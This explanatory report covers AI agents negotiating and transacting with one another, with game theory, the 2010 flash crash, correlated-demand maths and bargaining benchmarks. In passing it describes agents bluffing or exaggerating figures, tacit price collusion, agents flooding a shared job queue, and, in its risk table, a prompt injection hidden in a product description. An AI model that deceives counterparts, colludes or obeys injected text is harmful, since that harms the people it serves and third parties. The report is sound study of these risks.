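# Large numbers of AI agents negotiating and transacting against one another: collective outcomes and failure modes

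## What is different when AI agents deal with other people's agents?

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. People and firms use agents to compare prices, bargain, buy, sell and draft legal documents. When both sides of a deal use agents, the agents deal with each other on behalf of people or firms with different interests. Researchers in computer science, economics and law study what happens when many such dealings go on at once, because the combined result can be one that no agent or owner intended.

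### Agents and principals

An agent works in a loop, unlike a chatbot that answers a single question. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the loop in three steps. The language model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools (a web browser, a company database, a payment account) and observes the result, then starts again. Software around the model turns its text into actions and may stop at set points for a human to approve the next action.

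An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Suppose a bakery chain needs a year's supply of flour. It tells its agent to pay no more than $1.10 a kilo, and a mill tells its own agent to accept no less than $0.90. The agents keep these limits secret, trade offers and settle on $1.00, with delivery every Monday. Human purchasing managers negotiate the same way every day.

However, the bakery has less control over its own agent than it seems. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the designer's specification of an agent's goal to an incomplete contract. Nobody can write down in advance what the agent should do in every situation, so even its designers cannot be sure what it is optimising. If the bakery forgot to say whether a cheaper, weaker flour would do, its agent will decide for itself.

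The bakery knows even less about the mill's agent. The bakery did not choose its model, read its instructions or run its tests, and the mill may have told it to bluff about stock. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for exchanging messages between agents from different companies, does not change this. Rijo (2026) explains in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that one agent sees only what the other returns, not its reasoning, memory or tools.

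Better training would not remove the difficulty, because an agent that serves the mill faithfully will push the price up, just as the bakery's agent pushes it down. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each agent with its own principal cannot prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. An adversarial setting is one in which agents serve principals with conflicting interests, or in which some participants try to exploit others.

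### One owner or many

A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not they share an owner. The bakery might run four agents of its own to forecast demand, find suppliers, negotiate and check invoices. If these agents misread one another, the bakery can rewrite their instructions, make them exchange completed forms instead of free text, read every log, and switch all four off.

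Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, and describe two further tiers. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, as in a marketplace whose terms bind every seller. In an open environment, there is no common authority, and agents distrust counterparties by default. In both tiers, the bakery can still change its own agent, but it can only ask the mill to change the other one. This rules out many technical remedies. Hammond and colleagues note that a fix that requires every agent to use the same learning algorithm, or alters the agents' objectives, is unlikely to help when self-interested firms build their agents independently.

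A firm can move from one tier to another without deciding to. If it builds a customer-service agent for human callers and the callers start sending their own agents, the firm is running part of a system it does not control. Bargaining, collusion and disputes over who is bound by a contract arise mainly when agents have many different owners.

### What speed, copying, shared models and scale change

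Now let 5,000 bakeries and 5,000 mills do the same thing on the same morning.

Agents can act too quickly for people to notice mistakes in time. A person who takes ten minutes to review a contract would need more than a hundred eight-hour days to review 5,000, while agents could sign them all in a morning. Reid and colleagues expect failures to spread faster than people can step in, and oversight designed for escalation at human speed to become overloaded.

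Copying makes a good negotiator available to all 5,000 bakeries, but every copy has the same flaws. If one misreads a certain indemnity clause, they all may. Copying also makes cheating harder to deter. A purchasing manager who cheats can lose a job and a reputation, but an owner can delete an agent with a bad record and start another under a new name.

Bakeries that buy their agents from different vendors may still end up with much the same agent, because few companies can afford to train the most capable language models. This is likely to produce correlated behaviour, where many agents make the same choice at once because they share a model, instructions or information. Hadfield and Koh explain that this matters for prices because agents make mistakes when they buy for people. Prices can still reflect what people want, provided that each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and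 average out to zero.

Suppose each of the 5,000 orders is wrong by about 100 kilos. If the errors are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by 100 × √5,000, or roughly 7,000 kilos. If a shared bias makes every agent order 100 kilos too much, the total is off by 500,000 kilos.

The number of possible pairings grows faster than the number of agents. For example, 5,000 buyers and 5,000 sellers can form 25 million pairs, and an agent can approach far more counterparties than a human manager could by telephone. Each agent's best move also depends on what the others are doing, so Hadfield and Koh warn that small differences between human and AI behaviour can grow large once everyone has responded to everyone else.

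### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of such interdependent choices, gives each participant a payoff, which is a number for how good an outcome is for them. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which nobody can get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy. An equilibrium may not be good for any of the participants.

Suppose the bakery's agent and the mill's agent have agreed on a price and must now plan deliveries. Each can share its true figures for demand or capacity, or exaggerate them. If both share true figures, both save on storage and waste. If only one exaggerates, it shifts its costs onto the other. The payoffs below are invented and are in thousands of dollars, with the bakery's first.

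| | Mill's agent shares true figures | Mill's agent exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery's agent shares true figures** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Bakery's agent exaggerates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the mill's agent is honest, the bakery gets $3,000 when its own agent is honest and $5,000 when it exaggerates. If the mill's agent exaggerates, the bakery gets nothing when its own agent is honest and $1,000 when it exaggerates. The bakery does better by exaggerating in both cases, and so does the mill, so both agents exaggerate. Each business gets $1,000, though each would have had $3,000 if both agents had been honest. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story of two prisoners who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. Neither agent has malfunctioned or disobeyed, but each pair of businesses forgoes $4,000, and 5,000 such pairs forgo $20 million.

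Repeat business and penalties are familiar ways to discourage lying. A bakery that will need flour again next year has a reason to keep the mill's goodwill. A contractual penalty of more than $2,000 for false figures would make honesty more profitable in both columns, if anyone could detect them.

Software offers a less familiar route to cooperation. Hadfield and Koh point to a 2004 result by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed that cooperation can be an equilibrium of a single round if the players are programs that can read each other's code. Suppose both owners use a program that shares true figures if the other program is identical to it and exaggerates otherwise. Both then get 3. If one owner switches to any other program, the other side exaggerates and the owner who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. However, firms would have to show one another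 their code, and Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that this kind of mutual transparency had yet to find practical use.

Another argument for honesty applies when two agents are nearly the same, even if neither can read the other's code. If each will probably choose as the other does, the realistic outcomes are 3 each if both are honest or 1 each if both exaggerate, so honesty is the better choice. The writer Douglas Hofstadter named this reasoning superrationality in 1983. It remains disputed, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's, and exaggerating still gives an agent a better result whichever choice the other makes. If agents do act on this reasoning, the effect will not always be welcome, since rival sellers who run the same model could cooperate on high prices in the same way.

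### What counts as an emergent outcome

An emergent outcome is a result of the whole system that no single agent aimed at and that is hard to foresee from testing agents one at a time. People often use "emergent" more loosely, for anything an AI system does that surprises them, but the stricter sense is more useful here.

Some failures emerge only when agents interact. Suppose flour deliveries slow a little, each bakery's agent sensibly orders an extra week's stock, and the extra orders slow deliveries further. The market now has a shortage after a normal harvest, though no agent set out to cause one. Hammond and colleagues also distinguish emergence from accumulation. If 5,000 agents each overpay by $20, the total loss is $100,000, which anyone could work out by testing one agent and multiplying. An agent that orders ten years' worth of flour for one bakery is surprising, but a test of that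 agent might have caught the problem.

They also ran a small driving experiment that shows how tests of single agents can mislead. They trained two versions of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on different rules for emergency vehicles, one to pull over to the right as in the United States and the other to pull over to the left as in India. The models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 without this training. Each model could follow its own country's rule perfectly and still block the road when paired with the other. The experimenters deliberately chose conflicting rules, so the failure rate does not indicate how often real agents will conflict.

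### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

The most widely used classification of these problems comes from the same work, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025. Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to act well together despite shared goals. For example, if two of the bakery's own agents each leave it to the other to book the lorry, no lorry comes.

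Conflict is a costly failure to cooperate that happens because goals differ. For example, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent might escalate a $500 dispute into a lawsuit that costs each side $10,000. The taxonomy uses the word broadly, for any outcome in which goals partly diverge and someone could have done better without anyone else doing worse, so the bottom right cell of the table above counts as conflict even though nobody fought.

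Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms others, such as when the agents of different mills jointly keep flour expensive. The collusion is tacit if they do this by responding to one another's prices, without any stated agreement.

As AI agents get better at communicating and reasoning, they should miscoordinate less. But conflict and collusion stem from what the agents are trying to achieve, and greater ability may make them worse.

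The seven risk factors are conditions that make these failures more likely. The examples here are illustrations, not reported cases.

| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent has facts that another lacks | Only the mill's agent has the harvest figures, so the bakery's agent rejects a fair price as a bluff |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or connection alters the whole group | One broker's agent enters a wrong customs code, and hundreds of later contracts repeat it |
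| Selection pressures | Training and customers' choices favour some behaviours over others | Firms keep the negotiating agents that win the biggest discounts, and those happen to be the ones that bluff |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | Two wholesalers' agents each price just above the other, and both prices climb |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or use binding ones as threats | A bakery would pay early for a discount, but the mill's agent cannot show that the flour will arrive |
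| Emergent agency | A group of agents has goals or abilities that no member has | Separate agents for searching records, drafting and filing together run a mass litigation campaign |
| Multi-agent security | Interaction opens new routes of attack | A seller hides an instruction in a product description, and each agent that reads it passes it on |

The last example is a prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A single dispute can involve several of these factors. For example, private information may start it, feedback may escalate it, and lack of trust may keep the parties from settling.

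Other researchers have taken up the scheme. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks compiled from earlier classifications, gives multi-agent risks their own category with the same three failure modes. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) still refers to the seven factors, and says that safety tests of single agents cannot predict multi-agent dynamics. The scheme's popularity shows that its vocabulary is useful, but is not evidence that the failures are common. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the taxonomy, acknowledged that most of the dynamics had not yet appeared. Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of emergent agency among agents built on language models.

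### How far agent-to-agent dealing had come by late 2026

Strangers' agents now have the technical means to deal with one another. Before A2A, engineers had to write custom code for every pairing of agents from different companies. Under A2A, the bakery's agent fetches a file called an Agent Card from a standard address on the mill's website. The file lists what the mill's agent can do and how to log in. The bakery's agent then sends a message, and the mill's agent either answers at once or opens a task whose status the bakery's agent can follow. The task can pause for more information or for someone's approval.

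Google announced A2A in April 2025 and transferred it that June to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. The project's own statement, *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026), reports more than 150 supporting organisations and live use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. A companion standard, the Model Context Protocol, connects an agent to its own tools and data.

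Standards for buying and paying are less settled. According to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026), a group that includes Shopify, Stripe and Walmart is developing common rules for how consumers' agents deal with firms. The same trade publication, in *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), expects several payment protocols to coexist. In EconoTimes' *Mastercard Executive Outlines Two Payment Flows for Agentic Commerce* (November 2026), a Mastercard executive separates consumers' payments to merchants from payments between agents, and sees the latter as a route for new kinds of very small, very frequent transactions. A shared format lets the bakery's agent read a stock figure sent by the mill's agent, but does not ensure that the figure is true.

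Actual use seems to lag behind the standards. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found in mid-2026 that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare. Most public-facing agents had narrow tasks and strict limits. This finding can be reconciled with the A2A project's account, because an organisation can back a protocol without running much business through it, and the consultations covered only some firms.

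Consumers face fewer hurdles than firms because they don't need a risk department's permission. Newsroom America reports that in November 2026 Google began rolling out a mode for its Gemini assistant that phones businesses and completes purchases within spending caps. By then, consumers' agents had already begun using customer-service systems that firms had built for people.

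## How can agents that each act sensibly produce a bad result together?

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov warn in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) that a system may not behave well even when each of its parts does. Researchers understand two of the mechanisms behind this especially well.

Agents that each act sensibly can produce a bad result together through feedback loops or correlated behaviour. In a feedback loop, one agent's action changes what another agent sees, and the second agent's response pushes the first further in the same direction. Correlated behaviour requires no such response. The best-documented feedback loops involve simple programs that predate language models and have rules short enough to check by hand.

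### A $23.7 million book about flies

In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91, Eisen writes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. He watched the page for about a week and worked out how the two sellers of new copies were setting their prices.

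Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Both rules make commercial sense. Profnath presumably wanted to have the cheapest new copy by a tiny margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and meant to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it needed a markup and relied on its better customer ratings to attract buyers.

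Suppose bordeebook's price is P. Profnath moves to 0.9983 × P, and bordeebook then moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983 × P, or about 1.268 × P. One cycle raises the price by almost 27%, and the next cycle starts from the higher price. By the end of the second day, Eisen saw bordeebook asking $3,536,675.57. Eight more cycles took the price to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), Profnath then noticed and cut its price to $106.23 the next day. Bordeebook followed to $134.97, still 1.27 times Profnath's price. Under the same two rules, prices would take about 51 cycles, or just over seven weeks, to reach the peak again.

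The price grows without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, and shrinks towards zero if it is below 1. If both sellers used profnath's rule, the product would be 0.9966 and their prices would fall by about a third of a percent per cycle. Neither seller's rule takes into account the cost of the book or what anyone would pay for it, so nothing brings the price back to a realistic level.

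Neither seller could have found the fault by testing its own program. Against a rival whose price stays at $100, profnath's rule gives $99.83 and bordeebook's gives $127.06, and both look reasonable. Eisen points out that neither program had a sanity check. A maximum price of $500 in either would have stopped the spiral near that figure.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The book spiral probably cost the sellers at most a sale. A similar loop may have had much larger effects in the US stock market on 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index of leading US companies was down about 9%.

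The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, released their findings on 30 September 2010, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects them. Their account begins at 2:32 p.m. in New York, when a mutual fund group started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The fund's selling program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's total market volume, regardless of price or time.

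The rule looks cautious because it keeps the fund a small part of the market. *The Flash Crash*, a later study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reports that traders exchanged about 2.4 million contracts a day over the three days before 6 May. At that calmer pace, about 5,900 contracts a minute, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and finished in around two hours and twenty minutes. On 6 May it finished in 20 minutes. The same fund had made a sale of this size before, using some programs that did consider price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

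The regulators' staff explained the speed as follows:

1. The fund's program sold its first contracts, and many of the likely buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very often and hold little at any moment.
2. These firms soon wanted to reduce their holdings. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts more than they bought, while trading nearly 140,000 in total.
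3. All this trading raised the market's volume, although few lasting buyers had arrived.
4. The fund's program took 9% of the larger volume, so it sold faster and gave the other traders still more to pass on.

The economist Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, identified this loop between volume and selling as the central part of the official account. Its strength depends on how much trading each sale sets off. Suppose every contract the fund sells leads to five contracts of trading in the next minute. The program responds by selling 0.09 × 5 = 0.45 of a contract more, then 0.45 of that, and so on, for a total of about 1.8 times the original sale. If each contract sold leads to more than about 11 contracts of trading, each round of selling is larger than the last, and selling grows by itself as the book's price did.

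By 2:45:28, buyers' standing orders in the E-mini market had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to recover.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades, across more than 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures market had paused. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, pointed out that some shares kept falling while E-mini prices were already rising. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in those shares, but orders went to other venues that may not have coordinated with it. Slowing trading on one exchange is a sensible precaution, but here it may have sent sellers to venues with even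 fewer buyers.

### The dispute over what caused the crash

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash, so Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini transaction over four days, from more than 15,000 accounts. For the 16 most active short-term traders, the relationship between price changes and their buying and selling was the same during the crash as in the three days before it. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

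In an earlier version of the study, however, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that fast traders had not triggered the crash but had made the price swings worse. The two findings are compatible because a trader that sells quickly whenever its holdings grow does little harm on a normal day but can deepen a fall when one participant is selling far more than everyone else can hold.

The role of the fund's sale is also disputed. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the fund placed only orders that waited for willing buyers, which would make it harder to see how they drove the price down. The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found, however, that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which execute at once at the best available price. They suggested another possible weakness, a breakdown in the normal link between E-mini prices and the price of a fund tracking the same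 index. Other researchers found abnormal patterns of orders in the hours before the crash, and some accounts blame deliberate manipulation.

CFTC commissioner Chilton concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit. Economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and sellers were already struggling to find buyers when the large sale began. The evidence for a loop between volume and selling is good, since the fund's rule is known and its sale ran much faster than normal volume would allow. It is still uncertain how much of the fall in prices the loop caused.

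### When 1,000 agents ask at once

Correlated behaviour can overload a system even if no agent reacts to any other. Suppose a mill can load 150 lorries a day, and 1,000 bakeries' agents each have a 10% chance of requesting a lorry each day. The mill gets 100 requests a day on average, which is well below its capacity, but if the requests are correlated, they could still exceed 150 on some days.

Whether it does depends on how far requests stray from the average. Let N be the number of agents, p the probability that each requests one unit, and r the correlation between any two agents' choices. The correlation is 0 if one agent's choice gives no clue to another's, and 1 if they always choose alike. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, derive the variance of total demand:

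Variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

Each agent's choice has a variance of p × (1 − p), so N agents contribute N times that. For each agent, the variation it shares with each of the N − 1 others adds a further r × p × (1 − p). The square root of the total variance is the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average.

For the mill, N × p × (1 − p) is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 90. With r = 0.2, the bracket is 1 + 999 × 0.2 = 200.8, so the variance rises from 90 to 18,072.

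| Correlation (r) | Average requests | Standard deviation | Spare capacity, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 31 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 134 | 0.4 |

If the agents are independent, the mill gets more than 150 requests on fewer than one day in a million. With a correlation of 0.2, ordinary fluctuations in requests are much larger than the mill's 50 spare places. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice by watching a few agents, more than triples the standard deviation.

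How often the mill runs out of places depends on more than the variance. Suppose shared news moves all the agents' probabilities up and down together around an average of 10%. If these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a common modelling choice, a correlation of 0.2 means that requests exceed 150 on about 24% of days. Suppose instead that the agents act independently on four days out of five, and on the fifth they all follow a single decision, which has a 10% chance of being to request a lorry. The correlation is again 0.2, but the mill overloads on only 2% of days, when all 1,000 bakeries request a lorry.

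Adding agents does not solve the problem when their demands are correlated. With 100,000 independent agents, the standard deviation of total demand would be about 1% of the average, which is why electricity grids and telephone networks can serve millions of customers with modest reserves. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation stays at about 134% of the average however many agents there are. A planner who sizes a system assuming customers act independently could badly underestimate the reserves needed once those customers use similar agents.

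### How alike copies of one model are

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes this kind of sameness among the company's own Claude models. In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model all started work on a computer game at the same time. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and give it any name. Of the 30, 18 chose "mvp-game-loop".

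When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another test, Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each build something impressive. More than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can translate its own source code. They could have talked to each other and divided up the project ideas. The agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures.

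Clashing names are only a nuisance, but similarity between agents did more damage when their rewards depended on one another's choices. Anthropic had agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and let them communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. They defected even though they chose alike, which bears on the argument that near-identical agents should cooperate because each can expect the others to choose as it does.

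In one test, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote small programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. An agent that does this does better than one that asks once, but when every agent does it, none has an advantage and the requests clog the system. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

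These are selected examples, and Anthropic does not say how often each occurred. The job-queue figures describe a single run. Still, the examples show that agents can act alike even when they have a huge range of options, and that being able to communicate does not always lead them to make different choices. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on shared rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate.

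### Whether more capable agents cope better with scarcity

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) tested whether better agents learn to take turns, as one might expect. Seven agents repeatedly competed for between one and six units of a resource, as seven electric cars might compete for two charging points.

The agents used six language models from three families (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT), with GPT-2 appearing twice. The models are tiny by current standards, with 124 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Johnson chose them because devices such as cars may have to run a model locally, without a reliable internet connection.

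In each round, an agent's model received a list of how many agents had tried to use the resource in recent rounds, such as "3,1,2,4". It assigned a probability to each possible next number. Outside software, which was given the capacity, added up the probabilities of all the numbers within that capacity. The sum, q, was the model's estimate of the chance that there would be room.

Each agent also had a disposition, d, between 0 and 1, which determined how far it followed the forecast. Its chance of trying to use the resource was d × q + (1 − d) × (1 − q). If q was 0.8, an agent with d = 1 tried 80% of the time, while one with d = 0 went against the forecast and tried only 20% of the time. An agent scored +1 for trying when there was room or holding back when there was not, and −1 otherwise.

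Johnson compared five kinds of population, adding model diversity, learning and group formation in different combinations. Agents that learned adjusted their dispositions according to their scores. Each experiment with different models ran for 500 rounds and was repeated 20 times.

| Population | One to three units for seven agents | Four to six units for seven agents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent coin flips, weighted to match capacity | Least overload | More overload than different models that learn |
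| Identical models that learn | Most overload | More overload than different models that learn |
| Different models, no learning | In between | In between |
| Different models that learn | High overload | Least overload, close to zero with ample capacity |
| Different models that learn and form groups | High, but lower than without groups | Low, but slightly higher than without groups |

The results reverse when there is about one unit for every two agents. Johnson found the same reversal with 11 and 15 agents. With 15 agents, group formation reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points when there were six units and increased it by 8.9 points when there were ten.

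Johnson explains the switch by the size of the groups. The seven agents usually split into three that followed the forecast, three that went against it and one on its own. A group of three acting together causes an overload if there are only two units, but fits if there are four. Splitting into groups still helps when resources are scarce, because otherwise all seven agents can move as a herd. Demand from agents that move together varies roughly with the square of the group's size, so groups of three, three and one give 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, compared with 49 for a single herd of seven.

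Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars should give them identical, cheap software if it has two charging points, but invest in a mix of models that learn if it has five. This advice needs some qualification.

Johnson varied diversity, learning and group formation in this experiment, but not the size or quality of the models. The simplest population also had an advantage, because Johnson set its coin flips to the ratio of units to agents. With one unit and seven agents, each agent tries one time in seven, which by simple probability produces an overload in about 26% of rounds. The most elaborate population overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. Cheap software would do as well as the coin flips only if someone gave it both the capacity and the number of cars.

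When resources were plentiful, the most elaborate population avoided overload partly by asking for too little. Its average demand stayed at three or four units even when six were available. Coin flips weighted to use all six would cause an overload about 34% of the time but waste less capacity. The better approach depends on whether an overload means a short wait for a charger or a lost alarm from a hospital monitor.

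Johnson also reports that some agents benefited greatly from the chaos. With one unit available, agents that followed the forecast in the most elaborate population won 84.2% of the time. But an agent also "wins" by holding back during an overload, so these agents did not necessarily use the resource that often. Johnson programmed how the groups form, and acknowledges that it is an open question whether real devices would form such groups on their own.

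Johnson also cites evidence on larger models in support of the study's title. It comes from Mori and Johnson, who used a similar game but told the agents the rules, the capacity and the number of players. With four agents and two units of capacity, groups of larger models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for groups of smaller models. If each agent had decided by flipping a fair coin, the rate would have been 31.25%.

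The comparison is weak evidence that capability itself does harm, because the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how much randomness the experimenters added. It also does not show that correlation caused the result, because four independent agents that each asked about 74% of the time would produce the same 72.5%. The larger models may just have asked too often. Both studies show that a more capable agent does not automatically leave room for others.

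### How much different owners would help

Most of these experiments put agents in nearly identical situations, which makes the agents more likely to act alike. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and instructions and won't all be Claude models. The 5,000 bakeries have different stocks, customers and budgets, so their agents would not all order flour on the same morning even if they used the same model.

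Owners who write different instructions for their agents should get different behaviour, and there is some experimental support for this. In one set of runs, Mori and Johnson had three agents compete for a single unit and changed only the sentence or two describing their personality. Cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, about as often as well-calibrated coin flips would. Agents told that patterns repeat overloaded it in 81%, and optimistic agents in 89%.

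However, owners may write similar instructions. Few bakeries, for example, would tell their agent to let others go first. Outside events can also override differences between agents, such as when a report of a poor harvest reaches all of them within the same minute. Anthropic still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. Even a small correlation can greatly increase swings in total demand when there are many agents. With 5,000 agents, a correlation of 0.01 between any two agents' demand makes the standard deviation of total demand about seven times as large as it would be if they were independent.

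Variety is less useful against feedback loops. Profnath and bordeebook had different owners and probably different motives, and the price of the book rose because their rules differed. If bordeebook had copied profnath's rule, the price would have drifted slowly down.

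## What happens when two AI agents bargain with each other?

A weakness in how an AI agent bargains can recur in every deal it makes. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. In experiments, capable agents nearly always reach a deal with each other, but some models consistently get worse terms than others, and the people they represent may not notice.

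### The range in which a deal is possible

In the flour example, the bakery's limit of $1.10 a kilo and the mill's limit of $0.90 are what economists call reservation prices. Any price between them, in the range called the bargaining zone, leaves both businesses better off than no deal. If the mill needed at least $1.20, there would be no bargaining zone and both agents should walk away.

Liu, Gu and Song (2026), in *AgenticPay*, a set of 111 bargaining tasks for AI agents, measure each side's success by its share of the zone:

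Buyer's share = (buyer's limit − price) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

Seller's share = (price − seller's limit) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

At a price of $1.05 per kilo, the bakery gets 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 25% of the value the deal creates, called the surplus, and the mill gets 75%. On an order of 100,000 kilos, the surplus is $20,000, with $5,000 going to the bakery and $15,000 to the mill. A different price would divide the same $20,000 differently.

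Agents can create more value when they negotiate over several terms instead of only the price. Suppose the mill is short of cash, and payment in advance is worth $4,000 to it but costs the bakery only $1,000. If the bakery agrees to pay early, the surplus rises to $23,000. The mill can then cut its price by two cents a kilo, which leaves the bakery $1,000 better off than before and the mill $2,000 better off.

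### Patience and secrets

Patience affects how bargainers divide the surplus. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed two bargainers who take turns making offers, know each other's limits and lose value with each round of delay. A discount factor measures this loss. If the bakery's factor is 0.9, a deal one round later is worth 90% as much to it.

Let b be the bakery's discount factor and m the mill's. Suppose the bakery keeps a share x when it makes the offer, and the mill keeps a share y when it does. The mill will accept an offer only if it gets at least what waiting is worth, which is m × y, so x = 1 − m × y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − b × x. Together these give:

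x = (1 − m) ÷ (1 − b × m)

If both factors are 0.9 and the bakery makes the first offer, it gets about 53% of the surplus. If the mill's factor is only 0.4, the bakery gets 94%. In both cases the mill accepts at once, because it cannot gain by waiting.

Private information can prevent a deal altogether. Suppose the mill thinks the bakery's limit is equally likely to be $0.95 or $1.10, and can make one final offer. Asking $0.95 guarantees the mill 5 cents a kilo above its own limit. Asking $1.10 earns it 20 cents half the time, or 10 cents on average. The mill therefore asks $1.10, and half the time it loses a deal that would have helped both sides. It can't avoid this by asking the bakery for its limit, because a bakery that could pay $1.10 has a reason to say $0.95.

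In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when each side's limit is secret and nobody knows in advance whether a bargaining zone exists, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. This result applies even to more capable agents, as long as each keeps its limit secret and bargains for its own side.

### How close agents come to the best possible deal

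*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares AI agents with a game-theoretic benchmark for bargaining under private information. In the game, a shop buys goods from a manufacturer. Each unit costs $30 to make and sells to customers for $60. Only the shop's agent knows whether customers will want about 80 units or about 40, and the manufacturer's agent considers the two equally likely. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The best possible deal creates about $2,160 of surplus if demand is high and $960 if it is low, so a shop with high demand could gain by pretending it is low.

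Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the 2,160 negotiations of the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. The three most capable models captured 98.9% of the surplus, and the three weakest captured 91.0%.

The agents were slow, however, taking 2.98 rounds on average compared with 1.25 in the benchmark. Sellers that made the first offer typically proposed about 60 units, halfway between the two levels of demand and wrong for both. After discounting for delay, the agents captured only 66.2% of the surplus, compared with 96.4% in the benchmark. This loss depends on the experiment's discount factors, which cut an agent's profit by 10% to 60% for each round of delay. Real agents can exchange offers in seconds, so extra rounds would matter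 mainly if a person had to approve each one.

Weak models can also fail to close deals that are within reach. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash reached a deal in every AgenticPay task, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached one in only 51.4%. In nearly half of its failures, the two sides had come within $5 of each other.

### Which agent gets the larger share

When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers received on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Liang and Xu then had each company's most capable model bargain with the other two.

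| Model | Buyer's share against a copy of itself | Share when buying from the other two | Share when selling to the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 60% | 27% |

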